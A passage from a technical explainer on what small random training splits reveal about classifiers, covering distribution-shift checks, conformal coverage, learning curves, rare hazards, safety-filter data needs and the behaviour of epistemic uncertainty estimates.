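The official test films evidently come from a somewhat different population, most visibly among healthy children. The study could not determine why, because the dataset doesn't record how its makers acquired and selected the films. It did rule out duplicates as an explanation, since no test film was nearly identical to a training film.

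The 0.542 is a little above chance, possibly because the split is by patient. All of a child's films are on the same side of the split, so a classifier trained on one film labelled "training" can recognise the child in another. To prevent this, the evaluator also has to keep each patient's records together when holding records back.

The same study trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Inside the official training pool, it told pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.992. On the official test films it scored 0.496, no better than chance. Pooling all the films and splitting them at random risks putting the same file quirks in both the training and test sets, so the test could miss a classifier's reliance on them. Training on a tenth of the pool instead of nine-tenths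 would not remove this shortcut, which is so easy to learn that a few hundred films would probably be enough.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, turned the check into a formal test. They fit the classifier on half of the records from each side and test whether its accuracy on the other half differs significantly from 50%. They also compared this test with other ways of detecting shift. On COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all angles, their detection methods correctly reported no shift when they shuffled the pictures at random, and reported one when the training pictures covered half of the full rotation and the test pictures the other half. That shift did not harm a classifier trained to name the objects, so a real shift can be harmless. Serious harm can also occur without any shift when the training set is a small random sample.

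The check also works on splits that people only assume to be random. The official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, differ from each other. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The difference was highly significant but did not affect accuracy.

A score near chance is weak evidence against a shift when there are few records. The classifier-based test detected 21% of a range of artificial shifts with 100 test records and 67% with 10,000. An evaluator who trains on 50 records therefore learns little if the test can't distinguish them from the rest, and has to rely on knowing that the split was random. The test also looks only at inputs, so it cannot detect concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs.

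### What happens to guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction offers another way to separate the two cases. It replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, say 90%. In the "split" version, the evaluator sets aside $m$ labelled calibration records that played no part in training and proceeds as follows:

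1. Give each calibration record a score, for example one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label. A high score means the classifier found the true label implausible.
2. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. With 999 calibration records and a target of 90%, this is the 900th smallest.
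3. For a new input, output every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. After a random split, the calibration records and the new input are draws from one population, and the classifier was finished before it met any of them. The score of the new input's true label is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ scores. If $C(x)$ is the set of labels for input $x$, and no scores tie, then

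$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr[y \in C(x)] \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

This coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the quality of the classifier. A pneumonia classifier trained on 100 films gets the same 90% coverage as one trained on 9,000, but its prediction sets are larger. If its scores had no relation to the truth, each label would be in the set 90% of the time, and the average set would hold 1.8 of the two possible labels. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, but it doesn't help the doctor tell which one that is.

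Under a distribution shift, the symmetry fails because the new input no longer comes from the same population as the calibration records. Suppose the prediction set never contains the true label for 20% of the inputs at a new hospital, while the other 80% are like those at the original hospital. Coverage then falls from 90% to 72%. Chance is unlikely to produce such a drop, because with 1,000 calibration records, the coverage of a particular threshold is usually within one or two percentage points of the target.

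A shift towards easier cases can raise coverage, so 90% coverage at the new hospital doesn't prove that the population is the same. Even under a random split, the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If 37% of inputs are of types absent from training, and the prediction sets always contain the true label for familiar types, then overall coverage of 90% means coverage of only about 73% for unfamiliar types. These may well be the cases that matter most for a safety-critical classifier.

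Choosing calibration records raises the same problem as choosing tuning records. Taking them from the large remainder uses labels beyond the small training share. If they come from the training share instead, even less data is left for training, and the threshold varies more from one random sample to the next.

### Sampling whole patients or hospitals

So far we have assumed that each record is drawn independently, but medical and sensor records usually come in groups, and each group should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. *Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2021) warns that even neighbouring frames of one sensor recording form such a group, and that splitting them at random inflates the test score.

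If patients are assigned to the two sides at random, this still creates no shift, because both sides come from the same population of patients. But the effective amount of data falls, because for anything that varies between patients, $n$ is now the number of patients. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of patient. With a training set of 1,000 films from 1,000 patients, 37% of new patients would be of a type missing from the training set. With 1,000 films from 250 patients, 78% would be. The conformal guarantee needs a similar adjustment. Using one randomly chosen film from each calibration patient restores the symmetry with a random film from a new patient.

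The same reasoning is less convincing for hospitals, since a dataset may cover only two or three. Suppose a coin toss selects NIH rather than Mount Sinai to supply the training films. The classifier would still face a different population at Mount Sinai, even though one could call NIH a random sample of one from the population of American hospitals. Adding more NIH films would not make the training set resemble Mount Sinai's films, which Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish from NIH's almost perfectly.

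If 20 of 200 hospitals are chosen at random for training, it is again reasonable to describe the training data as a random sample. The classifier then learns from a small sample of hospitals, and including more of them would make the remaining ones more familiar. The evaluator can confirm that the description fits by scoring the train-versus-test classifier on whole hospitals held back from its training. That classifier should perform near chance, because knowing whether one hospital was assigned to training or test doesn't help to place another.

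### The earliest tenth of a time series

Training on the earliest 10% of the records is a small-training split but not a random split, because the date decides where each record goes. Something usually changes over time, so the early records are usually not as good as a random sample. If nothing changed, they would be, apart from any resemblance between neighbouring records.

Kimura and colleagues collected data on about 2.6 million outfits posted to a fashion website from 2010 to 2020. A classifier had trouble distinguishing pictures of clothes from adjacent years but did better the further apart the years were, which the researchers attribute to gradually changing fashions. The average outfit got 15.7 likes in 2012 and 37.4 in 2015. The earliest tenth of the outfits would end during 2013, so a program trained on it to predict likes would predict far too few for 2015. A random tenth would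 be the same size but would include outfits from every year in proportion.

An evaluator who trains on the earliest tenth of the data and sees a high error rate can't tell how much of the error comes from having little data and how much from the passage of time. A random tenth is a natural comparison because it has the same number of records without the change in population.

### Uneven folds

Some researchers do call chance differences between folds a shift. Moreno-Torres, Sáez and Herrera (2012) argue in *Study on the Impact of Partition-Induced Dataset Shift on k-fold Cross-Validation* that random folds can introduce covariate shift without anyone noticing. *Impact of Regressand Stratification in Dataset Shift Caused by Cross-Validation* (2022) extends the term to regression.

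Moreno-Torres and colleagues tested four ways of forming folds on 27 datasets with nine types of classifier. All four keep the share of each class equal across folds. The ordinary method otherwise assigns records at random. Two balanced methods put similar records into different folds, so that every fold covers every region of the input space. The fourth packs similar records into the same fold, leaving whole regions without a training example. The researchers counted how often a single experiment showed a real difference between two classifiers at least as clearly as an average over 200 reference partitions did. Even a well-behaved experiment would fail to meet this strict standard about half the time.

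| Method of forming folds | Share of experiments that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Balanced, improved version | 53% |
| Balanced, original version | 52% |
| Ordinary random folds with equal class shares | 39% |
| Similar records packed together | 1% |

The results support distinguishing deliberate separation by input from random variation between folds, even though the two share a name. Grouping similar records in the same fold made the comparison nearly unusable, and a larger dataset split the same way would still have regions missing from training. Random folds differ only by chance, which made single experiments less reliable but still usable, and repeating the experiment averages out these differences.

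Luck may matter more when the training share is smaller. Ordinary folds did 5 to 6 points worse than the original balanced method with ten folds, which train on 90% of the data, and about 20 points worse with two folds, which train on half. The number of repetitions also differed between these experiments, and none trained on less than half the data, so this is only a hint about training on a tenth. *A Comparative Study of the Use of Stratified Cross-Validation* adds that equal class shares across folds don't prevent large differences between them, especially when a class has few records.

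Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, distinguish random sampling variation from distribution shift. They studied the detection of facial muscle movements in video, repeatedly dividing the people in one dataset at random into three folds. The share of frames with a lowered brow ranged from 2.8% to 8.7% between folds. The choice of people alone changed F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are correct, by about ±0.065. They call this variation "split-level noise", and it was larger than the gap between the best and worst of 17 published methods on that dataset.

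The noise grew to ±0.099 when the number of folds increased from three to five, which raised the training share from 67% to 80% but left fewer people in each test fold. If chance imbalance were a shift caused by small training sets, the noise should have shrunk.

Differences between datasets were much larger. Raised upper lips appeared in 65% of the frames in that dataset and 1% of the frames in a dataset of patients in pain. Hinduja and colleagues resampled the people in each new dataset 1,000 times to check whether a change in performance was more than noise. For four of the twelve movements, the change in F1 was too large to be due to chance on every new dataset they tried.

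## Which failures a small training set exposes

A small random training set has fewer records from the same population, so its results are best read as one point on a learning curve. Errors that disappear as the training set grows are caused by too little data, while the rest have some other cause that more records from the same source won't remove.

### Reading a learning curve

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve as the true error rate at each training size $n$, averaged over all training sets of that size. One way to estimate the curve, according to the paper, is to repeatedly draw a random training set of size $n$ and test on the remaining data. When $n$ is small, this is a small-training split, so the test measures one point near the left end of the curve.

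Most curves roughly follow a power law with a floor:

$$e(n) \approx a\,n^{-b} + c.$$

Here $a$ sets the size of the part of the error that shrinks as training data grows, $b$ sets how fast it shrinks, and $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students trained standard models on 18 datasets, using from 1% to 100% of a training pool and always the same test set. The formula fitted 78% of the 1,648 resulting curves well.

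One task was to classify people by income from census records. For gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the fitted values were $a = 2.669$, $b = 0.679$ and $c = 0.079$, with error measured as one minus the AUC.

| Training records | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 362 (1% of the pool) | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.128 |
| 3,618 (10%) | 0.010 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
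| 36,178 (100%) | 0.002 | 0.079 | 0.081 |

When a classifier is trained on a tenth of the pool, only about a ninth of its error comes from having too little data, so an evaluator who examined its mistakes would mostly see cases that the fully trained classifier also gets wrong. With a hundredth of the pool, the share of error caused by too little data rises to more than a third.

The floor has several possible causes. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, separates the error that no classifier could avoid, because the labels are noisy or the inputs lack necessary information, from the extra error of a model too limited to express the best rule. Trying other models helps to tell the two apart. On the census task, the fitted floor was 0.079 for boosting and 0.099 for a random forest, so about 0.02 of the forest's floor seems to come from the model. On a task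 of predicting which telephone customers would leave, boosting would need about 16,500 records to reach an error of 0.15, and the other three types of classifier would never reach it.

A single small-training split can't separate the floor from the rest of the error, and even results from two training sizes fit a wide range of floors. On Polya, a dataset about signals in DNA, Rainforth and Wood's forest had an error of 21.0% when it trained on nine-tenths of the records and 23.8% when it trained on one-tenth. From those two results, the floor would be 19.6% if $b$ is 0.5, which is close to the median in Ding's study, and 16.0% if $b$ is 0.2. More training sizes narrow the range, but the estimate is still poor if the error is still falling at the largest size. Three of Ding's fits on a diabetes dataset of 768 people had a floor of zero, which is hard to believe because it would mean perfect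 predictions given enough patients.

### Why the curve has this shape, and when it doesn't

Novikov derives the power law from rare situations. Suppose a learner handles a situation correctly once it has seen it in training and fails otherwise. Its error is then the unseen mass, which is the total frequency of the situations it has not seen. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. With 1,000 of them, every additional 693 records cut it in half. If a few situations are common and many are rare, the error falls as a power law, because the learner sees the common ones early and the remaining error comes from the rare ones. For example, if the $k$-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$, the error after $n$ records falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data.

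This fits the idea that small training sets expose rare cases, but Novikov shows that other mechanisms also produce power-law curves, and warns against inferring the cause from the shape. The model leaves out generalisation, the ability to handle a new situation because it resembles a familiar one.

Some curves don't fall steadily. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured curves for about two dozen types of classifier on 72 datasets, with 25 repeats each, and found that 14% either rose somewhere or bulged in a way inconsistent with diminishing returns. Most of these came from a few types. The share was 2% for gradient boosting and 3% for random forests, but 38% for linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with a straight boundary. Its error peaks when the number of training records is about equal to the number of measurements per record. If each record has 100 measurements,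 an evaluator who trains on 100 records would see failures that might be less frequent with either more data or less. In 7% of the curves, the error got worse with more data and had not recovered by the largest training size. For those classifiers, a small-training split would make the full-data version look better than it is.

### What inverted cross-validation found

Rainforth and Wood's results show how differently datasets respond to the same cut in training data. The table gives the error of their canonical correlation forest on six of their 37 datasets, with the standard deviation between runs for the inverted version. (The inverted runs used 200 trees instead of 500, which probably matters little.)

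| Dataset | Records | Error, training on 90% | Error, training on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | 400 | 1.6% | 55.0% ± 3.8 |
| Zoo animals | 101 | 3.3% | 23.4% ± 10.8 |
| DNA splice sites | 3,190 | 3.0% | 7.5% ± 1.8 |
| Fertility diagnoses | 100 | 13.3% | 19.0% ± 8.2 |
| Wholesale customers by region | 440 | 31.0% | 35.6% ± 4.1 |
| Polya | 9,255 | 21.0% | 23.8% ± 0.5 |

Nearly all the face errors come from a lack of training data, because a purely random tenth of the data leaves out about a third of the people and usually includes only one or two photographs of each of the others. But most of Polya's errors already occurred with the full training set.

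The six forest methods in the study ranked in the same order, on average, in both tests. The canonical correlation forest was first, with an average rank of 2.43 in the ordinary test and 2.51 in the inverted one, and the random forest was last, with 4.97 and 4.88. The ranking was less stable on individual datasets. On the splice sites, both methods had an error rate of about 3.0% in the ordinary test, but in the inverted test the random forest's was 4.8% and the canonical correlation forest's was 7.5%. A small-training split therefore seems adequate for ranking similar methods over many datasets, but not for choosing one for a particular job. All six methods are groups of decision trees, so the result may not extend to comparisons between different kinds of methods, such as trees and neural networks.

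On two datasets, every method did worse in the inverted test than a program that always predicts the most common class. On the fertility diagnoses, such a program would be wrong 12.0% of the time, while the methods' inverted error rates ranged from 13.3% to 19.0%. On the wholesale customers, it would be wrong 28.2% of the time, and the methods' rates ranged from 31.2% to 36.7%.

The small training sets were only part of the problem, and they made an existing weakness more obvious. Even when they trained on nine-tenths of the data, all six methods had error rates above 12.0% on the fertility data, and five of the six had error rates above 28.2% on the wholesale data, with the sixth at about 28.2%. Rainforth and Wood suggest building information about the overall class ratios into the training.

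If a safety-critical classifier catches some of the dangerous cases, though, it may be acceptable for it to have a higher error rate than a program that always predicts the most common class.

### Rare hazards and small subgroups

A hazard that makes up one record in 1,000 is absent from about 37% of random training sets of 1,000 records. Another 37% contain exactly one example, and only 8% contain three or more. A random training set of 9,000 records contains about nine examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 8,000.

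Rare cases also tend to fail first when they are present, because they are on a steeper part of their own learning curve. *Representation Matters* (2021) varied both the size of a subgroup and the size of the whole training set, and fitted the subgroup's error with

$$e_g \approx a_1\,n_g^{-b_1} + a_2\,n^{-b_2} + c_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training records from subgroup $g$, $n$ is the total, $c_g$ is the subgroup's own floor, and the other letters are constants fitted for each subgroup. The formula described the measured trends well.

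Suppose the first term is $0.5/\sqrt{n_g}$ for both a common group and a rare one. Cutting the common group from 900 training records to 90 raises its error by 3.6 percentage points. Cutting the rare group by about the same proportion, from nine records to one, raises its error by 33 points. Because the rare group is a small part of the test set, this increase barely affects the overall error rate, so an evaluator has to report errors by group.

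The second term explains why small groups don't always suffer. Records from other groups also help, and they may be enough if the groups are similar. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tested the same formula and found that performance on some subgroups, such as patients grouped by gender in the medical dataset MIMIC, did not improve when they made up a larger share of the training data. A group's small size is a reason to expect worse performance, but how much worse depends on how different the group is from the others.

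A small training split removes ordinary records as well as hazards, whereas a real developer often has few hazards and plenty of ordinary data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) measured how much the extra ordinary data help. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negatives rather than only as many negatives as positives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on MASK, a test of honesty in language models. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

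So cutting the whole training set to a tenth may exaggerate the effect of having few hazards. To imitate a shortage of hazards, an evaluator could reduce only the number of hazards and keep the ordinary records. However, the extra negatives lowered sensitivity on text-message spam, which the probes had not trained on, by 3 points when there were few positives and by 6 points when there were more.

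### Filters for harmful content

Classifiers built on large language models can need surprisingly few training examples. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Meta model to reason about whether a prompt or response was harmful before giving a verdict. They trained versions of the model on random subsets of one dataset and tested them all on the same safety benchmarks.

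| Training examples | Average F1 on safety benchmarks | Average F1 on custom safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| 500 | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| 5,000 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Full training set | 0.841 | 0.878 |

Performance on the safety benchmarks levelled off at 5,000 examples, and 500 were enough for most of the improvement. But the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and it scored 0.774 before training on any of these examples. A kind of request missing from the 500 may still have been covered by the earlier training, so the unseen-mass formula greatly overstates how much is new to such a classifier. A small-training split is therefore a much harsher test of an intrusion detector trained from scratch than of a filter built on a language model.

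The averages also don't show whether detection of rare kinds of harm got worse. A filter could lose most of its ability to detect one unusual kind of request without much change in F1. In *ForeSight* (2026), a detector of harmful outputs likewise remained effective when trained on between 25% and 100% of a pool drawn from five datasets, but a quarter of a large pool is a mild test of scarcity.

Probes can be trained on much smaller sets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained them on as few as two examples and as many as 1,024. It tested whether sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as many features with only a few active at once, make better probes when data is scarce, and found no improvement on average. The study also varied class imbalance and wrong labels in separate experiments. Training on a small split of an imbalanced, badly labelled dataset would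 mix the effects of scarce data, imbalance and wrong labels.

### How much depends on the draw

The learning curve is an average, and Viering and Loog warn that a single training set may deviate from it significantly. On the zoo animals, error rates within one standard deviation of the average range from about 13% to 34%, so two evaluators who each trained the same kind of forest on one random tenth could easily report error rates that differ by a factor of two. On Polya, where a tenth is about 925 records, the same range is only 23.3% to 24.3%, so a single split would have been nearly enough.

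Comparisons between methods vary less than the error rates themselves if all the methods use the same splits. The random forest's error on the zoo animals was only 1.9 points higher than the canonical correlation forest's, far less than the spread between draws, but the difference was statistically significant over 150 shared runs. The test somewhat overstates the significance because the runs overlap, but a single run could not have established the difference.

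Results vary more between small training sets when a hazard is rare, because some sets may contain no examples of it. Suppose a hazard appears in one of every 1,000 records, and two evaluators each train a classifier on 1,000 records drawn at random. One may find that the classifier misses every case while the other finds that it catches several, and both may be right about the classifier they trained. To support a general claim such as "this type of detector misses valve failures", evaluators need to repeat the test on many random draws and report how many valve failures each training set contained.

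Results also vary with implementation choices, which repeating the draw doesn't test. Ding's students all used the same random seed, and so the same split, but the exponent $b$ still varied by about 14% from student to student because the instructions left open choices such as how to fill in missing values. Test errors also varied most at the smallest training sizes, so a small-training result depends more than usual on details that papers often omit.

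### Shortcuts that hold throughout the dataset

Some serious failures don't appear at any training size. A shortcut that holds throughout a dataset, as file properties did in the training pool of the children's X-rays, also works on the randomly chosen examples left for testing. Suppose that in a dataset of prompts, checking for alarming words gives the right label 98% of the time. A classifier that relies on those words will be wrong on about 2% of the test prompts, whether it trained on 90% of the data or 1%, and will look like a good classifier that needs little data.

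*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found signs of such a dependence in probes for harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly outperformed a method that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Evaluators can look for such shortcuts by holding out a whole dataset instead of splitting the data at random.

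The one advantage of a small-training split here is that its larger test set contains more exceptions to the shortcut, if the dataset has any. With 10,000 prompts, 2% of which break the rule, a test set of 1,000 has about 20 exceptions and a test set of 9,000 has about 180. An evaluator who reads 180 errors has a good chance of noticing that most of them are harmless questions with frightening words in them.

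The learning curve is little help in detecting a shortcut. A classifier needs few examples to learn a simple shortcut, so its error drops quickly and then stays flat, but the same happens when the task is easy. A very low error after training on a few dozen records is a reason to check which features the classifier uses.

The test misses consistently wrong labels for the same reason. If the software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports always reads "pneumonia cannot be excluded" as pneumonia, the mistake appears in both the training and test data. A classifier will then be scored as correct when it repeats the mistake and wrong when it recognises a healthy lung.

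## What the test shows about uncertainty estimates

An error does less harm if the classifier's uncertainty was high enough for the operator to reject the prediction. A small-training split is a convenient way to test how uncertainty estimates respond to scarce data, because it produces many errors and a lot of epistemic uncertainty. It shows much less about how the estimates would respond to a new population, and the high error rate can make a mediocre monitor look good.

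### Two gaps with one name

Scarce data, a wrong model and distribution shift all count as sources of epistemic uncertainty, but Detavernier and De Bock link them to two different gaps. Too few records or a model of the wrong form can create a gap between the learned distribution and the training population $P$, while a shift creates a gap between $P$ and the population $Q$ where the classifier is used. More records from $P$ can narrow only the first gap, because narrowing the second takes labelled records from $Q$.

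Scarce data and a shift also affect the uncertainty estimate differently. The software can base the estimate only on the training records and the new input. When data are scarce, it can retrain on resampled records and measure how much the prediction changes. Under a shift, it can raise the uncertainty only if the new input looks unusual. Concept shift may not change the inputs, so a COVID-19 film that looks like an ordinary pneumonia film will get the same uncertainty, even though the correct label is now different.

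### What an ensemble measures

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of models for the same task that differ in their training samples or random starting points. If the models disagree about an input, the training data evidently did not determine the answer.

Suppose there are $M$ models, and model $i$ assigns the probabilities $p_i$ to the classes for some input. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the $M$ predictions. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$ measures how spread out a prediction is. With two classes it runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for an even split. The three estimates are

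$$u_{\text{total}} = H(\bar p), \qquad u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i), \qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = u_{\text{total}} - u_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is their difference. The difference is never negative, because averaging predictions cannot make them less spread out than they were on average. (Detavernier and De Bock's earlier paper, *Robustness quantification*, prints the subtraction the wrong way round.)

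Take two models that estimate the probability of pneumonia from a film.

| Film | Model A | Model B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models disagree | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both are undecided | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both are confident | 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row the average prediction is 50%, so the total is 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the models. The second row has the same total, but the formulas assign all of it to ambiguity in the film.

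The third row is the dangerous case. Suppose both models trained on the NIH archive, which has only frontal films and a pneumonia rate of 1.2%, and the new film is a side view of a patient with pneumonia. If neither model finds a pattern it associates with pneumonia, both may output a probability near the base rate. They then agree almost perfectly, so the epistemic estimate is close to zero even though the answer is wrong.

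Resampling does not solve this. Detavernier and De Bock build each ensemble from ten bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement and the same size as the training set. A record that is the only one of its type will be missing from about 37% of the samples, so some models will be trained on it and others will not, which can produce useful disagreement. A type with no record in the training set is missing from every sample, so whether the models disagree about it depends only on how each happens to extrapolate. Bootstrap ensembles are therefore better at finding inputs whose type was rare in training than inputs whose type was absent.

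Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, put this limit into a formula. They start from the average loss of the ensemble's members, where loss measures how little probability a model gave to the word that actually came next. Part of this loss is irreducible. The rest divides in two:

$$\text{average member loss} - \text{irreducible loss} = \text{visible part} + \text{invisible part}.$$

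The visible part is the improvement from pooling the members' predictions, which is zero when they all agree. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that remains after pooling, including errors that all the members share. The ensemble's "aleatoric" term includes some of these shared errors, so it can be high even when the input is not ambiguous. For example, if two models both assign a 30% probability to pneumonia on a kind of film that always shows pneumonia, the formulas give 0.88 bits of aleatoric uncertainty when the true amount is zero.

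*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that randomness in training contributed more to the uncertainty of neural networks than variability in the data sample did, and that an ensemble varying only the random seed captured the seed effect well. If ten networks are trained on the same random tenth of the data, their disagreement therefore mostly reflects their random starts and training order. Measuring that disagreement can't replace retraining on several different tenths.

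### Training on a quarter of the images

The classic experiment on scarce data and unfamiliar inputs is in Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They trained each network on a quarter, half or all of the training images in one of two datasets. Networks trained on Make3D, which has 400 training images, estimated the distance to every point in a photograph. For classifying every pixel of a road scene, they used CamVid, which has 367 training images. They tested every network on test images from its own dataset, and also tested some networks on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes.

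The estimates of epistemic uncertainty come from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network 50 times, disables a random part of the network each time, and measures the spread of the outputs. The network learned to predict aleatoric uncertainty directly. The units differ between the two tasks, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Training images | Test images | Epistemic, distance | Aleatoric, distance | Epistemic, pixel classes | Aleatoric, pixel classes |
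|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Same dataset | 7.73 | 0.506 | 1.96 | 0.106 |
| Half | Same dataset | 4.38 | 0.521 | 1.66 | 0.156 |
| All | Same dataset | 2.78 | 0.485 | 1.36 | 0.111 |
| A quarter | Indoor scenes | 15.0 | 0.388 | 10.9 | 0.247 |
| All | Indoor scenes | 4.87 | 0.461 | 11.8 | 0.264 |

Training on four times as much data cut the estimate of epistemic uncertainty for familiar images by 64% in the distance task and by 31% in the pixel task. Kendall and Gal conclude that enough data can remove epistemic uncertainty for familiar inputs but not for out-of-distribution ones. The pixel task results clearly support this conclusion, because the estimate for unfamiliar indoor scenes was several times higher than for road scenes and rose slightly when the training set grew.

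The distance task supports them less well. Training on more outdoor images lowered the uncertainty estimate for indoor scenes by 68%, about as much as for familiar ones. The network trained on a quarter of the data was also more uncertain about familiar images (7.73) than the network trained on all of it was about indoor scenes (4.87). Someone who saw only one of these numbers could not tell whether the network had too little training data or had been given an unfamiliar kind of image.

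Kendall and Gal also state that aleatoric uncertainty doesn't rise on unfamiliar inputs. But in their pixel task it more than doubled, from 0.111 on street scenes to 0.264 on indoor scenes. Indoor scenes may be more ambiguous, but the increase could also occur because the method doesn't fully separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### When scarce data lower the estimate

Training on a small share of the data is a fair test of an uncertainty estimate only if having less data raises the estimate. With neural networks, it sometimes doesn't. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten image networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a thousand or more training images, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew, as expected, but below about a thousand it rose with more data. The estimates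 for correct and incorrect predictions were clearly different after training on many images but nearly the same after training on few, which made them little use for deciding which predictions to reject.

The effect was worst for large networks with little data. Fellaji and Pennerath used the epistemic estimate to tell CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never trained on. For those networks the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning that the estimate was typically higher for the CIFAR-10 images than for the house numbers. Small networks with a lot of data had the same problem, and the paper leaves the reason open. On handwritten digits, an easier task, more data lowered the estimate throughout.

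The ensemble formulas suggest how such a hole can arise. Epistemic uncertainty is high only when the members make confident predictions that conflict. Ten networks that have learned almost nothing may all give nearly equal probabilities to every class. Each prediction and their average then have about the same high entropy, so the epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference, is close to zero. The ensemble's ignorance is counted as aleatoric uncertainty, as in the second row of the pneumonia example.

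Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, followed this up by training simple networks on sets that grew from 0.5% of the available images to all of them. They proved that for exact Bayesian inference, which weights every possible model by how well it fits the data, extra independent records lower the epistemic measure on average. They therefore attributed the hole to how poorly practical methods approximate the exact calculation, rather than to the measure. They then counted how often moving to the next larger training set lowered the average estimate.

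| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Conflictual deep ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |

Label smoothing trains each network to give less extreme probabilities, which also makes the networks' outputs more alike. The last row shows the researchers' own remedy. Each network in the ensemble slightly favours a different class, as if it had been trained on one invented example of that class for every 20 real ones. The networks are designed to disagree without data, and real data gradually override their biases.

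The remedy makes the uncertainty estimate rise and fall correctly with the amount of data, but it does not make the estimate a better guide to which predictions to reject. Averaged over all training sizes and network sizes, the AUC for telling wrong predictions from right ones was slightly lower than for an ordinary deep ensemble on digits (93.2% against 93.4%) and CIFAR-10 (74.1% against 74.8%), and clearly lower on house numbers (78.2% against 82.6%). Detection of unfamiliar images improved on CIFAR-10, from 69.1% to 74.2%, but got slightly worse on digits.

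Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network whose epistemic uncertainty did increase as the number of training samples fell, but whose aleatoric estimate became unreliable when there were too few. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025), Rosso, Rossi and colleagues found that several popular estimates followed predictable laws as datasets and models grew, and that even large datasets seldom made epistemic uncertainty negligible. A regular trend at large sizes doesn't rule out a hole at small ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that those laws describe only the visible part of the uncertainty. In their small language models, the disagreement between members changed little with more text once training had passed a moderate length.

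An evaluator who tests a neural network's uncertainty estimate by training on a small share of the data should measure the estimate at several training sizes. If the estimate falls as the training set shrinks, a low value on a test case is very weak evidence that the network's prediction is reliable.

### Robustness quantification

Detavernier and De Bock ask how much epistemic uncertainty a prediction could withstand, instead of estimating how much there is. They call this robustness quantification. A prediction is robust if the classifier would still choose the same class even if the learned distribution were quite wrong.

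The method needs a generative classifier, which learns the joint probability $p(c,x)$ of each class $c$ together with each combination of features $x$. Let $\hat c$ be the predicted class and $r$ the runner-up. The simplest version replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the learned distribution with any other distribution at all. The replacement that does most damage puts all its probability on the runner-up with exactly these features. The prediction then stops being robust when

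$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p(r,x) + \varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(\hat c,x).$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the global robustness measure:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{global}} = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = p(\hat c,x) - p(r,x).$$

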